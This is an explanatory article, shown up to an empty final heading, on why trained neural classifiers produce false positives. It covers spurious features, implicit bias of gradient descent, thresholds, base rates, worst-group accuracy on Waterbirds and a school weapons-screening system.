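# Sources of false positives in trained neural classifiers and how to trace them

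## What a false positive is and how a classifier produces one

A neural classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and reports which of a fixed list of categories it contains. It produces a false positive when it reports a category that the input does not contain. For example, a spam filter might move a legitimate email to the spam folder, or an image classifier might report a hummingbird in a photograph of an empty bird feeder. The reverse error, a false negative, occurs when the classifier fails to report a category that is present.

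A common cause of false positives is an association left over from training. If bird feeders often appear in the training photographs of hummingbirds, the classifier may learn to treat a feeder as evidence of a hummingbird, even when there is no bird. Explaining such an error requires knowing where in the classifier the evidence adds up and at what point it produces a positive classification.

### From input to report

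The classifier is a network of small units called neurons or nodes. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives and passes on one number. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each connection between layers has a weight that multiplies the number passing along it. In an image classifier, the input layer holds the pixels, and later layers hold features, which are properties of the image that the network represents and uses, such as a ringed texture. The last layer of weights turns the features into one raw score per category, called a logit. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the classifier reports any category whose probability exceeds a threshold.

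The weights come from training, in which an algorithm compares the network's outputs for many examples with the labels people have given them, then adjusts the weights to bring the two closer. No engineer decides that a ringed texture should count towards "starfish", or that it should also count slightly towards another class.

### A starfish, a shell and an urchin that is not there

*Simplified neural network training example* (Häggström, 2023), a teaching diagram on Wikimedia Commons, shows how a false positive arises in a tiny network. The training images show starfish, which have a ringed texture and a star outline, and sea urchins, most of which have a striped texture and an oval shape. One training urchin is ringed, so the network learns a weak association between ringed texture and sea urchin.

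The network then receives a new picture of a starfish beside a shell. It detects the starfish correctly, but the starfish's ringed texture also sends a weak signal to the sea-urchin output. The shell sends another because its outline is somewhat oval, although the training images contained no shells. Together the two signals may be enough for the network to report a sea urchin.

Numbers make it possible to check how this happens. The weights in the following calculation are illustrative: they come neither from Häggström nor from a trained network. Let the sea-urchin logit be

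urchin logit = 0.6 × ringed + 0 × star + 2 × striped + 2 × oval − 1.2

The constant −1.2 is the bias, which sets how much evidence is needed to tip the output towards "urchin". The weight of 0.6 on "ringed" comes from the one ringed urchin in the training data. Suppose the starfish beside the shell has feature values of ringed 1, star 1, striped 0 and oval 0.4. Applying the weights and bias to these values, a calculation called a forward pass, gives 0.6 + 0 + 0 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.2.

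The network can apply the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), to turn a logit z into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the logit grows. The sea urchin logit of 0.2 becomes 0.55, so at a threshold of 0.5 the network predicts a sea urchin.

Removing the shell from the picture lowers the oval value to 0, the logit to −0.6 and the probability to 0.35, so the network no longer detects an urchin. Keeping the shell but setting the ringed weight to 0 gives a logit of −0.4 and a probability of 0.40, which is also too low for a detection. The error depends on both weak signals, so examining only the shell or only the ringed texture would give half of the explanation.

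Both are necessary here, but that depends on the picture and the weights. A shell with an oval value above 0.6 would trigger the report without the ringed texture. *Simplified neural network example* (Häggström, 2023), a version of the diagram published six days earlier, shows roughly this situation. Its training set has no ringed urchin, and the shell alone supplies the weak signal behind the possible false positive.

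Whether a classifier labels an input positive also depends on the threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from its machine-learning course, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. Both go to the spam folder at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first does at 0.95. Google warns against using 0.5 as a default when one kind of error is worse than the other or when the category is rare. If only 0.01% of emails are spam, treating everything above 0.5 as spam gives poor results.

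In the urchin example, a threshold of 0.6 would remove the false positive. The network would still detect a real ringed urchin (ringed 1, oval 1), which has a logit of 1.4 and a probability of 0.80. Raising the threshold further to reduce false positives would make the network miss unusual urchins before ordinary ones. At 0.85, it would miss the ringed urchin but still detect the ordinary striped ones, which have a probability of 0.94.

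### Separate outputs and softmax

So far, the starfish score has had no effect on whether the network detects a sea urchin. Many classifiers instead make the categories share a fixed total of probability, usually with a function called softmax. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Google's *Neural networks*, another page of the course, compares the designs on a picture of a pear. With separate sigmoid outputs the probabilities are 0.34 for apple, 0.18 for orange, 0.84 for pear and 0.07 for grape, which add up to 1.43. With softmax they are 0.19, 0.12, 0.63 and 0.06, which add up to 1.

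Softmax also needs a logit for the starfish, so suppose the starfish output has weights of 2 for ringed, 2 for star and 0 for the rest, with the same bias of −1.2. The starfish logit for the picture with the shell is then 2.8. Softmax gives the urchin a probability of e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + e^2.8), or about 0.07, and the network reports only the starfish. This removes the false positive without changing any of the weights behind the urchin's logit.

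It would be a mistake to conclude that softmax is the safer design. The same illustrative weights give these results for other pictures:

| Picture | Urchin logit | Starfish logit | Urchin probability, separate outputs | Urchin probability, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starfish beside shell | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Starfish alone | −0.6 | 2.8 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Shell alone | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
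| Starfish beside striped urchin | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

When only the shell is present, softmax produces a false positive, while separate outputs correctly report neither animal. Softmax has to divide all the probability between the urchin and the starfish even though both are absent, and the urchin gets 0.69 because the evidence for a starfish is even weaker. In the last row, both animals are present, but softmax gives the starfish only 0.35, so the network misses it.

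Softmax suits problems in which each input belongs to exactly one category. According to Google's page, it should not be used for inputs that can belong to several, such as a bowl of apples and oranges. In *YOLOv3*, Redmon and Farhadi (2018) removed softmax from an object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects and classifies what is in each. They did so because some datasets label the same box both "woman" and "person", while softmax assumes that only one label is correct. They found that the detector performed well without it.

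Later work has used separate outputs even where each image has only one correct label. In *SIDE*, Dubovik, Struski and colleagues (2025) argue that softmax can make a category look certain merely because its competitors scored low, as happens with the lone shell. Their image classifier uses sigmoid outputs and a threshold of 0.5, so it can report several categories or none. For a photograph of a rock python, it gave substantial scores to several similar kinds of snake, where a softmax classifier put nearly all the probability on one. Separate outputs also let the classifier report wrong categories alongside the correct one, so at the last stage of training they added a penalty for every wrong category whose probability exceeded the threshold, to push the classifier back towards a single correct report.

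An investigator has to know which output design a classifier uses before interpreting its probabilities. A high softmax probability may reflect strong evidence for the category or weak evidence for all the others, and the investigator can tell which by examining the logits.

### Core, spurious and harmful spurious features

In the worked example, the oval shape and the ringed texture both add to the sea urchin logit. The oval shape is a feature of sea urchins, but the ringed texture is mostly a feature of starfish and counts towards "urchin" only because of one training image.

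Researchers describe this difference using the terms core feature and spurious feature. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines a core feature as one that is always part of what defines the object, and a spurious feature as one that tends to occur with the object but isn't part of it, as fingers do with sticking plasters. In *DDB* (2025), core features determine the correct label, while spurious features correlate with it because of peculiarities of the dataset. In its example, the task is to recognise blond hair in a collection of celebrity portraits. Hair colour is the core feature. Long hair and female gender are spurious, since most of the blond people in the collection are women with long hair.

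The definitions give different answers for the ringed urchin. Its rings are not *always* part of a sea urchin, so they are spurious by Singla and Feizi's wording. But Singla and Feizi had crowdworkers sort features by whether they lay on the main object, on a separate object or in the background, and by that test the rings would not count as spurious, because they lie on the urchin itself. The working definition that fits best here is that a feature is spurious for a category if the classifier uses it because the two occurred together in training, although the feature does not imply the category.

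*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) defines harmful spurious features in three steps, using the example of hummingbirds and bird feeders. A feeder is a *correlated* feature because it often appears with hummingbirds but also appears without them. It becomes a *spurious* feature when the classifier uses it as evidence for a hummingbird. This isn't necessarily harmful, and people use context in the same way. It becomes a *harmful spurious feature* when a feeder alone, with no bird in the picture, is enough to make the classifier report a hummingbird.

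By this test, the ringed texture in the worked example is spurious but not harmful. It brings the urchin's probability to only 0.35 on its own, and its weight would have to exceed 1.2 to cross a threshold of 0.5 alone. At a threshold of 0.3, the same weight would be harmful. In the false positive with the shell, the core feature also contributes more than the spurious one. The oval shape, which belongs to the wrong object, supplies 0.8 of the 1.4 units of positive evidence. A false positive can therefore involve a spurious feature without being caused entirely by it.

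In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images and part of one in another 15%. They then gathered photographs of feeders and red flowers with no hummingbird. They display ten of these, and four different classifiers labelled every one as a hummingbird. Because they picked images on which the classifiers agreed, the result shows that these features can be enough to cause a false positive, but not how often they are.

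Some of these photographs show bees on the feeder, and the classifiers still labeled them "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet category. Neuhaus and colleagues call this error a spurious shared feature, which occurs when two categories share a feature and the classifier assigns it to the one that had it more often in training. Jets of water, for example, appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and classifiers label many fountains as fireboats. The empty feeder is instead a spurious class extension, in which the classifier extends a category to pictures that contain only the spurious feature.

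Later studies found similar errors in larger and more general vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words rather than choosing from a fixed list. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched for images that led three such models to report absent objects. They found more than 19,000 clusters of similar images, some 950,000 images in all, across 380 kinds of object. *Seeing What's Not There* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reported absent objects 15 times as often when spurious cues were present.

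Unlike any of these systems, the starfish diagram gives each texture and each outline its own node. Häggström added the caveat that real networks represent them as patterns of weights over multiple nodes. In the classifier that Neuhaus and colleagues examined, the last layer still computes the hummingbird logit as a weighted sum plus a bias, but the sum runs over 2,048 neurons, and none of them is labelled "feeder". They found the feeder in a weighted combination of neurons. In a comparable network, the five single neurons that contributed most to the hummingbird score did not reveal it.

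## Working out how a few training examples shift the weights

In the worked example, we assumed that one picture of a ringed urchin gave the ringed texture a weight of 0.6 towards "sea urchin". Whether a single picture can do this depends on the rule that training uses to change weights, which is short enough to derive in full.

### How one picture changes one weight

Take a single sigmoid output, such as the one for sea urchins. Let the label y be 1 if the picture contains an urchin and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the network's probability for "urchin". Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the probabilities are from the labels. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which for one picture is

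loss = −log p if y = 1, and −log(1 − p) if y = 0

so a confident mistake costs much more than a hesitant one. Gradient descent, the standard training method, works out how the loss would respond to a small increase in each weight, then moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss.

That response is the product of two factors. A change in the weight alters the logit in proportion to the feature's activation, which is the number that stands for how strongly the feature is present. A change in the logit alters the loss in proportion to p − y. For an urchin, the slope of −log p is −1/p and the slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), and their product is p − 1. The same steps for a picture without an urchin give p. Multiplying the two factors and reversing the sign, because training goes downhill, gives

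change in weight = learning rate × (y − p) × activation

The learning rate is a constant that sets the step size. Softmax outputs follow the same rule, where p is the category's softmax probability.

A weight changes only on pictures in which its feature is active. Each picture of a ringed urchin raises the weight on the ring feature, and each picture of any other ringed object lowers it. The size of the change depends on how wrong the current probability is.

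Suppose the training set has ten starfish (ringed 1, star 1), nine ordinary urchins (striped 1, oval 1) and one odd urchin (ringed 1, oval 1). All weights start at 0, so every picture gets a probability of 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. On the first step, each starfish lowers the ringed weight by 0.05 and the odd urchin raises it by 0.05, which leaves it at −0.45. If the odd urchin had no rings, the weight would be −0.5. So far, rings count against "sea urchin", and the odd urchin has had little effect on that weight.

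### Why badly fitted pictures dominate late in training

As training goes on, the odd urchin gains influence over the weights relative to the ordinary pictures. After the first step, the ordinary pictures have an error (the gap between label and probability) of 0.28, while the odd urchin still has an error of 0.49 because its rings and its oval outline almost cancel out. Once a picture's logit is well on the correct side, each further unit divides its error by nearly e. An urchin with a logit of 2 has an error of 0.12 and one with a logit of 6 has an error of 0.0025, so the first changes the weights about 48 times as much.

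Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where this process leads for a linear classifier, whose logit is a weighted sum of fixed features. They assume that some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. Doubling such weights always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. The weights grow without limit, and only their direction, meaning their sizes relative to one another, converges.

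Their argument for the direction the weights settle on is that, late in training, each example contributes to the weight change in proportion to e^(−m), where m is its logit, counted as positive on the correct side. As the weights grow, the contributions of well-fitted examples become negligible compared with those of the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors. The accumulated weights therefore come to consist almost entirely of multiples of the support vectors. This condition also defines the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. An equivalent definition that is easier to calculate with is that the maximum-margin weights have the smallest sum of squares among all weights that put every training example at least 1 unit on the correct side.

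In symbols, Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution and ρ(t) is a remainder that grows far more slowly than log t. The logarithm matters in practice. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but for almost all datasets the direction closes in on ŵ only in proportion to 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million merely halves the remaining distance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent treatment of deep-learning theory, describes late training as a period in which the weights mostly get longer while slowly rotating towards the maximum-margin direction. A real classifier stops somewhere along that path.

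The theorem also requires plain gradient descent with small enough steps and no penalty on large weights. Adam, a popular training method that adapts the step for each weight, has a different bias. For deep networks, *Position* (2026) points to a 2020 extension by Lyu and Li, who observed on small image collections that margins kept growing with further training after the network stopped making errors on the training images. An investigator can apply the theorem most safely to the last layer, where the logit is a weighted sum, while treating the features feeding into that layer as given.

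### What one ringed urchin does

The maximum-margin weights for the starfish and urchins are simple enough to find by hand. The first row of this table shows the weights with ordinary animals only, and the second row shows them with the one odd urchin added. The bias is 0 in both cases.

| Training pictures | Ringed | Star | Striped | Oval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary starfish and urchins | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
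| The same, plus one ringed oval urchin | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the first set of weights, a starfish has a logit of −1 and an ordinary urchin a logit of +1, as the definition requires. The odd urchin would get −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, which is on the boundary. The simplest way to raise its logit to 1 without changing the others is to ignore texture and decide by outline, with a star outline counting against "urchin" and an oval outline counting for it.

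So the ringed weight does not become positive. In Häggström's diagram the odd urchin creates a weak association between rings and urchins, but in this calculation it erases the evidence *against* urchins that rings had supplied. The effect on new pictures can be the same:

| Picture | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|
| Shell without rings (oval 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ringed shell (ringed 1, oval 0.4) | −0.3 | 0.4 |
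| Starfish beside shell (ringed 1, star 1, oval 0.4) | −0.8 | −0.6 |

The ringed shell is now a false positive. The weights keep growing during training, so only the signs in the table have a fixed meaning. When the training pictures reach logits of 5 and −5, the ringed shell has a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88. A plain shell was a false positive all along, and the rings had kept the ringed shell from being one too. The starfish beside a shell, the diagram's example, is still classified correctly because the star outline now counts heavily against "urchin". This training set would not produce the weight of 0.6 assumed earlier.

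An investigator who searched this classifier for a large positive weight on rings would not find one, and might conclude that the odd picture was not to blame. The investigator could see the picture's effect by comparing the weight on rings with what it would have been if the classifier had been trained without that picture.

The second row of weights is also a limit that training approaches especially slowly. The ordinary urchins lie exactly on the margin but contribute nothing to the solution. Soudry and colleagues call such datasets degenerate, and the rate of convergence they guarantee for them is slower still. In practice, the ringed weight stays somewhat negative while the star and oval weights outgrow it. By then, the one odd urchin raises the ringed weight at each step by almost as much as all ten starfish together lower it.

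A pattern gets a positive weight when it occurs only in the target category. Suppose that one urchin has spots instead of stripes, and that nothing else in the training set is spotted. Every update to the spotted weight is upwards, because no training picture can lower it. With the bias held at 0, the maximum-margin weights for striped, oval and spotted are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.33. Spots alone give a positive logit, which makes them a harmful spurious feature at a threshold of 0.5. If the urchin had both stripes and spots, it would already be easy to classify. The spotted weight would still rise above 0 in training, but its share of the total would shrink towards zero.

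### Adding a pattern to a handful of images

*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports tests of how few examples of such a pattern a real network needs to learn it. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (items of clothing), with 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), with 50,000. In each, they picked a target class, such as the digit zero, and added a fixed pattern to between one and several thousand of its training images. Of the seven patterns they used, three were small and local, three were random noise of increasing strength spread over the whole image, and one imitated the shape of the digit one.

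They then measured the *spurious score*. This is the share of test images for which

p(target, image with pattern) − p(target, image without it) > ε

where ε is 1 divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for these collections. With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly between zero and three altered images, for all three collections and both target classes they tried. In some cases one image out of 60,000 was enough. Across the patterns, the score correlated closely with how much the pattern changed the image, with coefficients from 0.84 to 0.98.

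The score is not a false-positive rate, because it also counts a test image whose probability for "zero" rises from 0.02 to 0.15, even though the network still reports the right digit. The paper also measured accuracy after adding the pattern to every test image from outside the target class, which is a better guide to errors in the reported class. With no altered training images, this accuracy was already lower than normal, especially for the strong patterns, because heavy noise confuses a network whatever it has learned. It began to fall further at around 10 to 100 altered training images, and only this further fall is due to the association.

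Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. It stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR10 across all the networks, and varied somewhat more on Fashion. Ordinary test images don't contain the pattern, so a standard accuracy check can't find the problem.

Because artificial noise is unusual in photographs, Yang and colleagues also tested natural images. They used NICO++, a collection of photographs in sixty classes, each taken in one of six contexts such as autumn, grass or dim light. They removed every training image of one context, then put back a few that all showed the same class, for example aeroplanes in autumn. They trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier already pretrained on ImageNet, and counted how many autumn photographs of *other* things it classified as aeroplanes. Putting back ten photographs raised the count significantly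 in five of nine such trials and had no significant effect in the other four. This result is better evidence about everyday classifiers than the noise patterns are, because the false positives were on real photographs.

The design of the network also mattered. On MNIST and Fashion, simple fully connected networks learned a small local pattern from fewer than 100 images, and a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, needed slightly more. The deeper convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10 did not learn the small pattern at all. A network with 134 million weights was slightly less affected than one with 270,000, so size did not predict how strongly a network was affected. The finding that a few examples suffice therefore applies to strong or widespread patterns, and a network may not learn a small mark in one corner.

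Weight decay and random noise added to the training images both lowered the spurious score at suitable strengths, with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but neither removed the association. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight that only three images reinforce fades more easily than one that thousands reinforce. The noise blurs the pattern. Clipping the size of each update did not help.

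Yang and colleagues trained the finished networks for another 70 passes through the data without the altered images, and the spurious scores stayed about the same. The update rule may explain this. A feature missing from the remaining images has an activation of 0, so further training doesn't change its weight.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) cites a more recent study in which a small number of examples made a model rely mainly on a spurious feature, provided that the feature was simple and the core feature in those examples was complex. That condition resembles the one in the urchin calculation, where the odd picture kept its influence because the classifier could not easily fit it by other means.

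### Why a network uses the background when the animal would do

No training image links a rare pattern to another class, so no example trains the network against using it. Common spurious features usually have exceptions. Most cows in a training set may stand on grass and most camels on sand, but a few cows will stand on sand and a few camels on grass. The animal's shape gives the right answer every time, so it is not obvious why a network should use the grass at all.

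Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give the best-known answer in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*: networks tend to rely on the simplest features. They define a feature as simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. A single cut on colour might separate swans from bears but misclassify some polar bears as swans, whereas shape needs a more complicated boundary and makes almost no mistakes.

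In one experiment, researchers joined two images, with a handwritten digit above a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. They then tested the trained networks on images with one half replaced by a random digit or vehicle. Accuracy fell to chance when they replaced the digit but did not change when they replaced the vehicle, so the networks had ignored the vehicle completely and would classify a truck under a zero as a car. In a further experiment with artificial data, the networks relied on a simple feature that allowed at most 95% accuracy, even though the complex features allowed 100%.

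This fits poorly with the maximum-margin result, because a boundary that used both features would have had a larger margin than the one the networks learned. However, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues describes how a linear classifier weighs features it already has, whereas Shah and colleagues studied which features a network comes to represent. Their experiments also used data built for the purpose. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute the use of such data to the lack of a general definition of a feature, and give a rigorous one for networks with a single hidden layer.

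Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) constructed tasks in which the core feature is as simple as the spurious one and always predicts the label correctly, while the spurious one does not. One task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with an extra input that stood in for background colour and agreed with the label more often than not. A maximum-margin classifier used the extra input even though it could separate the training digits perfectly without it. When they reversed the correlation at test time, accuracy was worse the stronger the correlation had been in training. They trace such failures to two imbalances in the data, which they call statistical skew and geometric skew.

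Statistical skew concerns how long training lasts. Suppose a training set has 100 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and 90 show the animal on its usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. Let shape be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and background +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The maximum-margin classifier gives the background a weight of 0. But on the first step of gradient descent, 90 photographs raise the background weight and only 10 lower it, so it reaches 0.8 times the weight on shape. Later the 10 exceptions have larger errors than the rest, and the background weight levels off where the two groups balance, at half the natural logarithm of 90/10, or about 1.1. The shape weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically.

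The background therefore becomes less important relative to shape but keeps its weight. A photograph of an empty meadow, with shape 0 and background +1, has a logit of 1.1 and is classified as a cow with 75% probability. With 99 matching photographs out of 100, the probability is 91%, and more training does not lower it.

Geometric skew comes from the variety of real images and affects even the maximum-margin classifier. In the extreme case, no two animals share any detail of shape, so the classifier needs a separate weight for each of the 100 photographs. If it relies on shape alone, it needs 100 weights of size 1, and their squares sum to 100. If it also gives the background a weight of 0.79, the 90 typical photographs need shape weights of only 0.21 each and the ten exceptions need 1.79, and the sum of squares drops to 37. The maximum-margin solution is the one with the smallest sum, so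 it uses the background for the typical photographs and memorises the exceptions. Real cows do resemble each other, which makes the reduction smaller. Nagarajan and colleagues found that linear classifiers did not rely on the spurious feature when a task of this easy kind had neither skew, and they also demonstrated the effects of both skews in neural networks.

Fazla and Hashemi combine simplicity and frequency in a single condition. In a simplified model of a network, they prove that it learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature early in training if

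(strength of spurious feature) × (2α − 1) > (strength of core feature)

where α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The factor 2α − 1 is the 0.8 of the cow example. When 95% of examples agree, the spurious feature has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature to be ahead, and when 60% agree it has to be five times as strong. While the condition holds, the expected output for the exceptions is on the wrong side in the early stages. "Strength" is a quantity in their model with no agreed way of measuring it in a photograph, so the inequality explains more than it predicts. They also watched it happen in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, a collection of land and water birds set against land or water backgrounds. The contribution of the background to the logit levelled off long before that of the bird.

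The learning rate partly determines whether the network later stops relying on the spurious feature, according to *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025). Large steps make the logits grow quickly while the network still relies on that feature, so it soon misclassifies the exceptions with high confidence. In the cow example, suppose the network judges by background alone. With logits of 1 and −1, the 90 typical photographs have a combined error of 24 and the ten exceptions 7. With logits of 5 and −5, the errors are 0.6 and 9.9, so nearly all of the weight change comes from the exceptions. With small steps, the exceptions never come to dominate the weight change in this way, and the network can keep the spurious feature while memorising the exceptions one by one.

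Barsbey and colleagues found that larger learning rates reduced reliance on spurious features in several kinds of network, including a Swin Transformer trained on celebrity portraits. The Swin Transformer is larger and more modern than the networks in the 2020 experiments. They also extended Shah and colleagues' dataset of digits glued to photographs to ten classes, with exceptions in 10% of the training images, and again a larger learning rate shifted the networks towards the harder half. The preference for simple features is therefore less fixed than the original experiment suggested. However, training breaks down if the learning rate is too high. The proposed mechanism also works through the exceptions, and a pattern like those of Yang and colleagues has none, because it never appears in the training images of another class.

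## Measuring false positives and the conditions in which they occur

Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the false associations that Yang and colleagues' networks had learned, because it combines every kind of error on every kind of input into one number. To find such a fault, an investigator has to count false positives separately and compare how often they occur under different conditions.

### The confusion matrix and the threshold

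A confusion matrix is a table that counts a classifier's correct and incorrect results on inputs whose true category is known. The illustrative matrix below is for a sea-urchin classifier with a threshold of 0.5, run on 1,000 pictures, 100 of which contain an urchin.

| | Classifier reports an urchin | Classifier reports no urchin |
|---|---|---|
| Urchin in the picture | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
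| No urchin in the picture | 27 false positives | 873 true negatives |

The false-positive rate is the share of inputs without the category for which the classifier reports it:

false-positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives) = 27 / 900 = 3%

Precision is the share of reports that are correct:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 90 / 117 = 77%

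Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of real cases that the classifier finds, here 90 out of 100. A low false-positive rate does not guarantee high precision, though the two are easy to confuse. In this example, only 3% of the pictures without an urchin set off a report, but 23% of the reports are wrong.

All three rates depend on the threshold. Suppose the same classifier gives these results at three settings:

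| Threshold | Urchins found | False positives | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98 | 90 | 98% | 10% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 27 | 90% | 3% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 3 | 60% | 0.3% | 95% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes 24 false alarms and misses 30 more urchins.

Precision usually rises with the threshold, but a strong spurious feature can prevent this. If an empty bird feeder gets a higher score than a half-hidden hummingbird, any threshold that excludes the feeder also excludes the bird. The investigator therefore needs to look at the scores of the false positives as well as their number.

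### Why rare categories produce mostly false reports

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that contain the category. If 100 of 1,000,000 inputs contain it, a classifier with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% finds 95 of them. It also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900 inputs, so its precision is 95 / 1,095, or about 9%.

In general, for a base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f,

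precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The false-positive rate in this example would have to fall to about 0.0095%, less than a tenth of its present value, for half of the reports to be correct. The classifier's accuracy of 99.9% does not reveal this problem, and a program that never reported anything would have an even higher accuracy of 99.99%.

A test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples can be just as misleading. On 1,000 of each, the same classifier would produce 950 correct reports and about one false report, a precision of 99.9%. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over from the test to real use if the inputs are otherwise similar, but the investigator has to recalculate precision for the real base rate.

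Small test sets also give imprecise estimates of low false-positive rates. A classifier that produces no false positives on 1,000 negative examples could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%, since a classifier with that rate has about a 5% chance of producing none.

If the category never occurs, every report is false and precision is zero, however good the classifier is. This is nearly the case in Baltimore's city schools, where a system called Evolv screens students for weapons as they arrive. School officials gave the following figures in CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. The system processes 14,000 entries each morning in 27 schools and raises an alert for roughly 30% of them, or about 4,200 a day, nearly all for items such as laptops and drink containers. It detected no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in part of the next. The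 false-positive rate is also high, at about 30%. Recall can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many weapons passed through undetected.

### How an average hides a spurious feature

An overall false-positive rate is an average over inputs that may have very different rates. Suppose that 1% of inputs contain a spurious feature and have a false-positive rate of 8%, while the rest have a rate of 0.03%. For a million inputs without the category, the illustration gives:

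| Inputs | Number | False positives | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |
| Without the feature | 990,000 | 297 | 0.03% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,097 | 0.11% |

The overall rate of 0.11% is close to the 0.1% of the earlier example, but the feature accounts for about 73% of the false positives. An investigator who suspects the feature can compare how often it appears in the false positives with how often it appears in all inputs. A feature present in 73% of the false positives and 1% of the inputs is a strong lead, although another feature that often occurs with it could be the real cause.

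A small test could miss the problem. Among 1,000 randomly chosen negative examples, about ten would contain the feature, and there is a 43% chance that none of those ten would cause a false positive.

The overall false positive rate also changes when the inputs do. If the feature became ten times as common, perhaps because someone moved a camera, the rate would rise from 0.11% to 0.83% without any change to the classifier.

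### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Researchers often study this problem with Waterbirds, the dataset of land and water bird images that Fazla and Hashemi used. Its makers cut birds out of one set of photographs and pasted them onto land or water backgrounds from another, such as forests or lakes. About 95% of the training images of each kind of bird have the matching background. The last column below shows how a classifier would do if it used only the background.

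| Group | Training images | Accuracy when judging by background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Land bird on water | 184 | 0% |
| Water bird on water | 1,057 | 100% |
| Water bird on land | 56 | 0% |

This classifier would be right on 95% of all images. If "water bird" is the positive class, its false-positive rate would be only 5%, because few land birds appear on water, but the rate would be 100% for the land birds that do.

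*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) defines worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy in any group, where a group is a combination of a label and a spurious feature. The background-only classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero. Real networks also use the bird, so they rarely fail this completely, but Hill and colleagues note that standard training can give high average accuracy while accuracy on the smallest groups is no better than random guessing.

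Average accuracy hides the fault only when the test images have roughly the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training images, as they do when the test set is a random sample of the data. The Waterbirds validation set, which is used to check a network during development, has a more even mix. If each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, the background-only classifier would score 50%, and the average alone would reveal the problem.

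Worst-group accuracy does not separate false positives from misses. Low accuracy for water birds on land means that the classifier misses water birds, while low accuracy for land birds on water means that it mistakes land birds for water birds. Someone investigating false "water bird" reports needs the accuracy for land birds on water, even if another group does worse. Small groups also make the measure sensitive to labelling mistakes, which Waterbirds is known to contain. In a test group of 56 images, one wrong label shifts the accuracy by almost two percentage points.

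The larger limitation is that somebody has to name the spurious feature and label the test images for it. Hill and colleagues point out that the groups are often unknown in advance or difficult to label. If a classifier had also learned to associate boats with water birds, it might misclassify land birds photographed beside a boat on a beach. A comparison of land and water backgrounds might not reveal these errors, because they would be averaged with the results for all land birds on land.

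Even a named feature can be too broad. CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, marks comments that mention identities such as a race, gender or religion. Hill and colleagues combine these identities into one feature, while some other researchers keep them separate. If a classifier wrongly flagged comments about one religion, the combined feature would average those errors with the results for every other identity, making them harder to see.

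Every image in Waterbirds contains a bird, so results on its four groups don't show how the classifier would label an empty lake. Testing this requires images that contain only the spurious feature.

### A false gun alert at a Baltimore County school

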